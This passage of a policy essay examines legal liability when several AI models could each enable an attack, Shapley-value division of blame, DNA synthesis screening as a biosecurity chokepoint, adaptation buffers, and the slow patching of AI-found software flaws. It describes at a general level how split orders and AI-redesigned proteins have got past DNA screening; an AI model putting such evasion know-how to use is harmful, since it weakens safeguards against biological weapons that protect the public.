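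The Californian exclusion also covers only information. A model that breaks into a computer network by itself does more than repeat a public manual, so its developer could not rely on the manual's existence to claim the exclusion. If several AI companies offer the same dangerous advice and it isn't available elsewhere, none of them can cite the others to exclude its own risk from the definition.

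### Who is responsible when either source would have been enough?

A company might lose in court even if it were right that its model added little marginal risk. If either of two models would have been enough for an attack, the usual "but for" test of causation clears both developers, just as it clears each soldier in a firing squad, so a court might not rely on that test.

American courts faced the same problem in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by the railway merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railway liable for the whole loss. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* generalises the rule by treating each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the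 same time.

Williams and colleagues give a harder example, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine's exposure is enough, and the worker would still become ill if any one of the five had not exposed him. Some courts would nevertheless hold every company liable. Otherwise, all five would escape liability because each could point to the other four.

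Most AI misuse would differ from these cases because the attacker would use only one model. The developer of an unused model would not have contributed to the attack, even if its model could have done the job. Courts do not normally excuse a gunman because a second gunman was ready to shoot the same victim. The developer of the model that was used would likely face a similar objection if it argued that the attacker would otherwise have used another model.

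Courts can still reduce compensation for harm that would probably have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed the company's live wires and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court allowed the claim but said damages should reflect that the fall would probably have killed or seriously injured him. An AI company might ask a court to reduce damages because its user would otherwise have downloaded another model. It would have to show that the user probably would have done so and caused the harm with it.

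Other doctrines help victims who cannot identify which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who was hit in the eye and could not prove which of them had shot him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his, a rule called alternative liability. It might suit a case in which an attacker used one of two negligently protected models and nobody could tell which, though a closed service's records could help to identify the model. The rule works best when every possible culprit is before the court, which is unlikely if copies of many models are in circulation.

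Market-share liability extends the idea to a whole industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the DES her mother took in pregnancy. Because many firms had sold the same drug, the California court allowed her to recover from each in proportion to its share of the market. This approach fits AI models poorly because they differ in capability and safeguards, so a developer with half of all users may account for far less than half of the danger. Nobody has reliable figures for how often people use each open-weight model, either.

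Besides causation, the victim would usually have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and had been careless, and the developer could argue that the criminal's deliberate act relieved it of responsibility. The competitor clauses might make carelessness easier to prove against the companies that use them. Williams and colleagues note that a company which recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. OpenAI's promise to announce any such change is good for transparency, but the announcement could also be used as evidence against the company.

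### Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

Courts have to decide who pays in a particular dispute. Economists have a more general method of dividing a joint result, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. To calculate it, they suppose that the contributors arrive one at a time, measure how much the result changes as each arrives, and average each contributor's changes over every possible order.

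Suppose model A and model B are each sufficient for a harm with a value of 1.

| Order of arrival | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When two sources are each sufficient to cause a harm, we attribute half of the harm to each. If we instead measured each source only by what would change if it alone withdrew, we would attribute none of the harm to either, as if it had no source. With n equally sufficient sources, each receives 1/n, so a company's share falls as others join, but the shares still add up to the whole.

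The calculation can also include the attacker. The attack requires him and at least one of the two models, and the three can arrive in six possible orders. The attacker completes the requirements in four of those orders and each model does so in one, so he receives two-thirds and each model receives one-sixth. This fits the common view that a criminal bears more responsibility than the companies whose tools he could have used, while still assigning some responsibility to the companies.

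The method also works with probabilities. For example, it can be applied to the criminal group whose account, download and training routes gave it a combined 0.79 chance of success.

| Route | Reduction if only this route closes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.21 | 0.345 |
| Download | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Training | 0.09 | 0.185 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.79 |

An official who can close only the account route should expect a reduction of 0.21, not the Shapley value of 0.345, because the other routes will remain open. The Shapley values are more useful for dividing the cost of a joint defence, or for showing three companies that each belongs to a group whose combined effect is 0.79.

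A critic could object that the method treats the first developer and the tenth alike. The first gave people a capability they had lacked and gave later developers an excuse to do the same, so it may deserve more blame than the method assigns by averaging over hypothetical orders of release. The result also depends on what counts as a source. If company A releases two models that are each sufficient and company B releases one, A receives two-thirds of the blame when we count models and half when we count companies.

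A deeper limit of the Shapley value is that it can be a poor basis for blame when one model is distilled from another. Suppose company B secretly copied its model from company A's and could not have built it otherwise. A's model is sufficient alone, while B's contributes nothing unless A's exists, so the Shapley value assigns everything to A. That correctly identifies where the capability came from, but A may have protected its model carefully, while B copied it by fraud and released it without safeguards.

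## Can control move to a step that every pathway shares? The case of biology

If every would-be attacker must later pass through the same step, regulators can guard that step instead of working out how much each AI model adds to a danger. Biology is the best candidate for this approach. People can learn how to misuse biology from several sources, but building a biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory work. One of the most important materials, synthetic DNA, usually comes from specialised companies that can see what a customer has ordered.

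### Four sources of knowledge

Someone who wants biological knowledge can ask a general chatbot, read published research, get help from a trained biologist, or use a specialised AI tool. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes the specialised tools as AI systems trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to support research and engineering. The most notable are design tools, which can propose new proteins and other molecules. They are valuable for making medicines and vaccines, but some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

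The four sources suit different people. A chatbot can explain a textbook to a beginner, but a design tool is of little use to someone who cannot interpret its results. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that biological tools generally require specialised expertise, which is a barrier to misuse.

AI agents may lower that barrier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that agents can plan, use outside software and carry out complex tasks on their own. A person who cannot operate a design tool might ask an agent to do it. Safeguards on general models would then also limit who can use design tools, but only until an open-weight model can operate those tools equally well.

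### Why rules for language models miss design tools

Biological tools usually need too little computation to reach the thresholds in EU and Californian law. President Biden's executive order set a lower federal threshold for biological models, but the order is no longer in force.

The laws are also written for large companies that control their models. But university researchers build many design tools, and often publish the code and parameters so that other scientists can check and reuse their work. A university group may have no safety staff, and once it has published the code and parameters, it can't cut off a user's access.

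The refusals that developers train into chatbots are also hard to transfer to design tools. These tools take in and produce technical data instead of ordinary language, and a vaccine researcher's request may look much like an attacker's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, has criticised current regulation because early risk assessments overlook the distinctive features of design tools and practical safeguards for them are unavailable. One option is to let only vetted scientists use the riskiest tools, but that conflicts with the habit of publishing such tools.

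RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools for their Global Risk Index. They examined each tool for dangerous capabilities and potential for misuse, and sorted the tools by level of concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
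|---|---|---|
| Red: high concern | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: needs a case-by-case assessment | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so their developers can no longer restrict who uses them. But the survey covered only state-of-the-art tools, so the share of Red tools among all biological software is probably lower. A Red rating means that a tool performs a function someone could misuse, not that it lets a person build a weapon.

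CLTR had earlier recommended assessing these tools from published literature and expert consultations. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, call this an effective and feasible alternative to testing each tool directly. It is probably the only practical way to cover dozens of small academic projects, but an assessor who relies on publications can miss abilities that nobody has written about. The results also go out of date. RAND is therefore building an observatory that would search for new tools automatically, refer the most worrying ones to experts, and share the more sensitive findings only with governments.

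### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Knowledge is of limited use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

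The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented laboratory work with viruses. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI increasing it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

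The interval is wide because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. When the researchers combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. A larger share of the AI group also succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

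Five participants completed the core sequence using only the internet, so chatbot refusals would not have stopped them. But 144 of the 153 participants did not complete it, including some who left early or missed too many sessions. For novices, the practical work was a bigger obstacle than a lack of information.

The trial cannot show how dangerous AI is in biology today. It used models from mid-2025, and newer models or specialised tools might help more. Many participants also used the AI poorly, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for it to examine. A trained biologist would start with the skills these beginners lacked. On the other hand, the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

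The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers registered the main comparison before participants began, so they could not choose it to suit the result.

### How companies check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by post. The company can check the order and the customer before making anything. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, the company investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use.

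The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes the customer check as the expensive part of screening. Free software can compare sequences, but staff may have to review a customer's publications and employer and check sanctions lists. The paper cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

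IFP compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which governments could intervene, including sales of laboratory equipment. It preferred DNA for three reasons. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it. A DNA order also shows something about the customer's purpose, whereas a pipette could be used for anything. And only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, because the process is technically difficult.

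Nearly every pathway involves buying DNA, though a state laboratory that already holds a dangerous pathogen may not need to. Every pathway requires materials and laboratory work, but no government could usefully investigate everyone who buys a pipette. DNA screening covers slightly fewer pathways than such broad controls would, but it is much easier to enforce. For the pathways it does cover, halving an attacker's chance of getting the DNA halves the chance of success, wherever the knowledge came from.

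### The law in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to check orders and customers. Governments have started to write it into law, but none of the United States, the EU or the UK requires every supplier to screen.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
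| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Issued in November 2026, with full effect in October 2027 |
| EU | Biotech Act | All businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK | Screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

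The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, certified suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and software by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

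The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. The remaining quarter matters most, because an attacker can avoid the policy by staying outside the federal funding system. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the uncovered group also includes legitimate scientists who do sensitive work.

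Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting mandatory screening, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June. AI companies have an interest in mandatory screening because it places the duty on another industry, but leading DNA manufacturers, which would bear the cost, also signed the letter. Gammack says that suppliers want enforceable rules because a company that skips the checks can win orders away from companies that perform them.

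The EU's proposal is broader than the American policy. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. Under UK guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some regulated organisms, customers should also prove that they can legally have the material. The guidance is not legally binding, although the government has made mandatory screening a priority.

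### Suppliers that do not screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening procedures that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so, and the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest, so the share of orders screened could be much higher than 10 percent. But the figure suggests that someone refused by one supplier can often try another.

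Zakaria and colleagues argue that protection depends on the least strict combination of safeguards available. IFP disputes the idea that one careless supplier makes everyone else's screening useless. It argues that if attackers do not know which suppliers screen, any order might alert the police, and that this risk will deter some of them.

An example shows when IFP's argument works. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, and 90 percent of those recognise a dangerous one. An attacker who chooses a supplier at random has a 28 percent chance of getting the material on the first attempt. If refusals have no consequences, the chance of success within three attempts is 63 percent. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28 percent. If the attacker can identify a supplier that does not screen, the rest of the system makes no difference.

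Reporting and secrecy therefore matter as much as the number of suppliers that screen. IFP's own model, which includes deterrence and repeated attempts, suggests that raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, while the benefits grow rapidly above 50 or 60 percent. IFP recommends a target of 80 percent by 2030. Monrad and colleagues (2026) repeated that target in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work at Sentinel Bio, developed the IFP strategy and fund projects in this field, so the model comes from committed supporters of screening.

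IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison is imperfect because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas someone planning a biological attack might place only a few orders. But the attacker may also fear arrest more, since it would end the whole plan.

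The 80 percent target will be difficult to reach without China. IFP estimates that 33 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. Universal screening in the United States and the EU would therefore cover only 36 percent, well below the level at which IFP's model predicts a large benefit. China has no national screening mandate, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the IGSC.

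American rules can influence some foreign companies because those companies want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States makes 30 to 40 percent of the world's DNA purchases, and think that rules for its whole market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A foreign company with no American customers would not have this reason to improve its screening.

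Certification may also conflict with the secrecy needed for deterrence. IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. But researchers with federal grants need to know which suppliers they may use. A law that covers every supplier would largely remove this problem, because customers could no longer assume that an unlisted company did not screen.

### Split orders and AI-designed proteins

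A supplier that screens can still miss a dangerous order if the customer splits it up. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six sent them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test, so membership of the consortium did not guarantee that a supplier would catch such an order.

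IFP says that experts hotly debated the study's methods, but that several unpublished tests support its general conclusion that screening across the industry is inadequate. Better software could examine a customer's orders together instead of one at a time, but this would not help if the customer used several suppliers that didn't share information. The new American policy will require verified screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, who could then notice a pattern. Services that checked orders for many suppliers could also notice one, but the technology is at an early stage, and distrust between the United States and China makes international sharing harder.

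AI design tools also make screening harder. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and a design tool can change a protein's sequence considerably while aiming to preserve its function. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this weakness by using AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and submitting the results to existing screening software. Thousands of the variants went undetected, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

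The researchers worked with the software's suppliers to correct the problem before publishing. The improved software detected 97 percent of the most dangerous variants, GlobalSpec reported. Even a small miss rate can matter when a tool produces thousands of designs. But the researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. An attacker would need laboratory work to find out.

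The correction applies to altered versions of known proteins. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the danger of entirely new proteins would be harder to predict. Screening software would have to judge a sequence by its function, with no known threat for comparison. American regulators had planned to require a step towards this kind of screening in October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. NIST is now responsible for setting the standard. Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests also found differences in how well screening tools recognise fragments of AI-redesigned sequences.

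IFP considers these technical problems less urgent than getting more suppliers to screen. An attacker doesn't need to use AI to deceive a screening system as long as they can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. That seems right for now, but wider screening will become less useful if design tools improve faster than screening software.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA without an outside supplier seeing what it makes. If these machines became cheap and could reliably make long pieces, buying DNA would no longer be a step that most pathways share. IFP says people cannot easily reproduce commercial gene-length synthesis at home, so the suppliers still matter.

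The new American policy requires these machines to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This moves the check from the supplier to the machine. As with ordered DNA, the requirement applies only to buyers with federal funding. The EU's proposal would also require screening in the machines, and the UK's guidance recommends it.

These rules will work best if governments apply them before many machines are in use. Manufacturers can build screening into new models but may not be able to add it to older ones, and a determined owner might tamper with the controls. IFP says that nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

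### Why hacking has no equivalent supplier

Hackers need no special material. Computers and internet connections are widely available, and buying them doesn't make a seller suspect a crime. Hackers who want money still have to collect and spend it, which gives investigators a chance to catch them, but spies and saboteurs don't have to take that step.

The nearest equivalent to DNA screening is securing the target. Repairing its flaws has an advantage over screening, because nobody has to judge a customer's intentions or recognise a suspicious order.

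But many more people have to do the work. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, while millions of servers were vulnerable to php2shell. One software maker can write a repair for all of them, but each owner, or a company acting for the owner, has to install it. An attacker who finds one server repaired can try the next, often with almost no effort. By contrast, a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and may waste weeks, and a refused DNA order may alert the police.

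Governments can strengthen the target in biology too, with vaccines, treatments and protective equipment. A RAND report in August proposed nine strategies to reduce the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a role for public health bodies as well as AI companies. These defences take longer to reach people than software repairs. A company can send a software repair around the world in a day, though many owners will take much longer to install it. Even in the fastest vaccination campaign in history, against COVID-19, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

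## What is a delay worth?

A rule that cannot stop a dangerous capability from spreading may still delay the spread. Defenders can use the extra time to repair software, stockpile protective equipment or plan for an attack. How much time they get depends on when people can reach the capability through other pathways.

### The earliest route sets the date

A route may open when a developer publishes a strong enough model, or when training one becomes cheap enough. If the routes to a capability open after t_1, t_2, …, t_n months, people can first get it after

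T = min(t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

where min means the smallest of the numbers. Suppose a criminal group could get a hacking capability from a stolen model after 6 months, from an open-weight release after 10, or by training its own model after 24.

| Routes closed | Capability arrives after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | |
| Theft | 10 months | 4 months |
| Open release | 6 months | None |
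| Theft and open release | 24 months | 18 months |

Preventing the open release gains no time on its own, but it adds 14 months if the government also prevents the theft. The other routes also limit how much time is gained by slowing one. Better security that postponed the theft from month 6 to month 9 would gain 3 months, but postponing it to month 15 would gain only 4, because the open release would come in month 10.

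Nobody knows these dates in advance. Suppose the open release is equally likely to come after 4 months or after 16, which still averages 10. Preventing the theft then gains nothing in the first case and 10 months in the second. The average gain is 5 months, but there is an even chance of gaining nothing.

The value of the delay depends on when the defenders start work. If they start today and need 12 months to repair the software the group would attack, they are exposed for 6 months with every route open. Closing the theft route cuts this to 2 months, and closing both routes eliminates it. But if they start only when the attacks begin, they are exposed for 12 months whichever routes the government closes. In that case, the delay prevents attacks only until a route opens.

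### Adaptation buffers

AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should plan for this kind of delay instead of trying to deny access permanently. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

She argues that a control on a capability has to cover more and more people because the capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

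Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could, for example, help power companies rework their security or use the best models to build new defensive tools. Defenders with early access to those models can start before most attackers do. Toner thinks this advantage helps in some cases but is only one part of adaptation.

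Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and Toner supports limited delays for this reason. They can also lengthen it through better forecasting, which lets defenders start preparing earlier. Foreseeing a capability three months before any model has it gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its release by three months, and forecasting doesn't restrict anyone's access to a model.

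### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what defenders could do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions, and divide it into three kinds of measure. Applied to terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, these are:

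- **Avoidance** makes the attack less likely. States could agree to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists, which would deter some of them.
- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed. Grid operators could use AI to find and repair flaws in their systems.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals could install backup power, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid.

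A hospital generator supplies power during an outage whether the cause is a storm or an attack, and whichever AI model the attackers used. Remedies like this therefore protect against routes that the government has failed to notice, which rules on particular models cannot do.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. Knowing about a risk is not enough, as governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known. AI may also create risks faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage could be permanent.

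### When prevention has to come first

The opposing view is that some capabilities have no adequate defence, or none that anyone could prepare in time. Barnett's case for banning dangerous training rests partly on this concern. Toner partly shares it, and does not apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to that threat. Even with ordinary misuse, she says, the buffer could be too short if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

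She still thinks it is better to focus on using the buffer well than on restricting access. That is persuasive for most hacking, but less so for an attack that could kill millions before any defence was ready. In that case, expensive and imperfect prevention might be worth more than a defence that comes too late.

Prevention has to be feasible, however. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the enormous effort needed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which included a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The limits were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Synthetic DNA may play a similar role for biological weapons, but hacking requires no comparable material.

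Four kinds of evidence would help to show which approach suits a capability.

| Evidence | Favours adaptation | Favours prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to put a defence in place | Shorter than the capability lag | Much longer than the lag |
| Effect of a defence | It stops every attacker who relies on the same weakness | Attackers can easily get around it |
| Damage from one successful attack | Society can recover | Mass death or another permanent loss |
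| People who must act | A few organisations | Millions of people or most governments |

A flaw in a popular browser fits the middle column well, because one company can write a repair and send it to users automatically. An engineered pandemic fits the last column better. Power grids are harder to classify, but a government could learn more by timing how long operators take to install an urgent repair. If they took longer than the lag even with extra money and staff, the case for prevention would be stronger.

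For software, the value of a delay also depends on whether defenders can ever run out of flaws to fix. The overlap between two teams' discoveries helps estimate how many flaws there are. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, including 40 of the same ones. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40 percent of all the flaws, for a total of 200. If the teams had only 4 flaws in common, the estimate would be 2,000, and fixing the ones they had found would leave attackers many others to exploit.

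Overlap seems to be increasing. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees the same flaws rediscovered more often as models improve. This is encouraging, but different models may be finding the same easy flaws, which would make the method underestimate how many remain.

### What defenders did with the lead in 2026

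Selected defenders had Mythos Preview for just under five months before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3. Their head start may have been longer for the hardest attacks, since no open model could adapt the php2shell exploit in October. Defenders found flaws quickly during this period. Anthropic's count of 129,000 flaws covers 33 organisations, which are only some of its partners, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

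Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software. The table compares May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) with November figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
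| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched tripled. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may be mistaken. Outside firms had also confirmed thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, partly because it lacked the capacity.

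Critics have made the record look worse than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 "reported findings", and only 15 new fixes since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checks these claims against the dashboard and concludes that some of the criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. The 37,966 are possible flaws, most of which Anthropic has not reported to anyone. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches, up from 421 in Garrity's earlier review. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

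VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The figure doesn't show why the others weren't exploited. Defenders may have repaired them before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have wanted them.

Microsoft's monthly updates suggest that many repairs came after the lead over open models had narrowed. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) lists 163 fixes in April, 138 in May, 208 in June, 621 in July, 398 in August, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft released 1,528 fixes from April to August and 2,387 in September and October. It may have found many of the later flaws during the summer. It also used its own system of several AI models, so restricted access to Mythos Preview does not explain the whole increase.

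### Getting patches onto computers

A patch protects only the people who install it, and companies often have to test an update first to make sure it does not break other software. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the large batches of patches are straining companies' security teams. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) cites research by the company Socura that found 22 percent of British security chiefs had called in sick or booked leave to avoid the monthly update.

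It can help to start with the flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Only one of October's flaws was in that group, and the American government gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. By then Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws in 2026, and the government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of those known to be exploited. But a team that waits for a flaw to appear on the list is exposed to the first attackers who use it.

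Most repairs take far longer than three days. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites two studies. In one, organisations took an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them. In the other, they took 358 days to fix half the flaws in components from outside suppliers. If they fixed a constant share of the remaining component flaws each day, they would fix 21 percent in four months and 34 percent in seven.

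Outside components take longer to fix, partly because companies may not know which ones their software contains. IBM and Red Hat estimate that a flaw in one common Java component could affect 285,000 business applications. Fixing each separately would take 5.7 million hours of work.

Attackers can move faster. A patch shows them where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from public information in only eight hours. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can exploit even small public clues, so keeping a flaw secret while maintainers repair it gives less protection than before.

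Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, with more time for systems that are hard to update. The change makes sense if attackers would soon find the flaws themselves, but otherwise it reveals the flaws to them before some users are protected.

Maintainers are also short of time to check reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* says that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. About one vulnerability report in ten led to a published flaw. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report for curl takes hours or days, but the fix is usually quick. Google has stopped accepting submissions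 to its reward programme for open-source flaws until at least early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

A trial by Microsoft and GitHub in November suggests that defenders would gain more from careful checking and proposed fixes than from longer lists of flaws. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reports that their AI system found 9,791 possible flaws in six open-source projects. After automatic sorting and a check by specialists, maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed fix, and had repaired 55 of the flaws by 15 November. That is 56 percent, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's reports. The trial was small, however, and its projects may have been unusually responsive.

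### Defences that take longer than the lag

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking. This gives a sense of which defences people could finish in that time.

| Defence | Time needed | Finished in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | Two weeks on average, early in Project Glasswing | Yes, if maintainers can keep up |
| Fixing serious flaws in applications | 55 days on average | Mostly |
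| Fixing flaws in outside components | About a year for half of them | A fifth to a third of them |
| Developing the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine | Nearly 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence | No |
| Vaccinating low-income countries against COVID-19 | More than two years for adequate coverage | No |
| Bringing in the new American policy on DNA screening | 11 months from publication to full effect | No |
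| Passing the EU's AI Act | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | No |

Governments can sometimes act much faster under existing powers. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 three days after its release. But ordering a company to disable a model does not create defenses such as vaccine factories.

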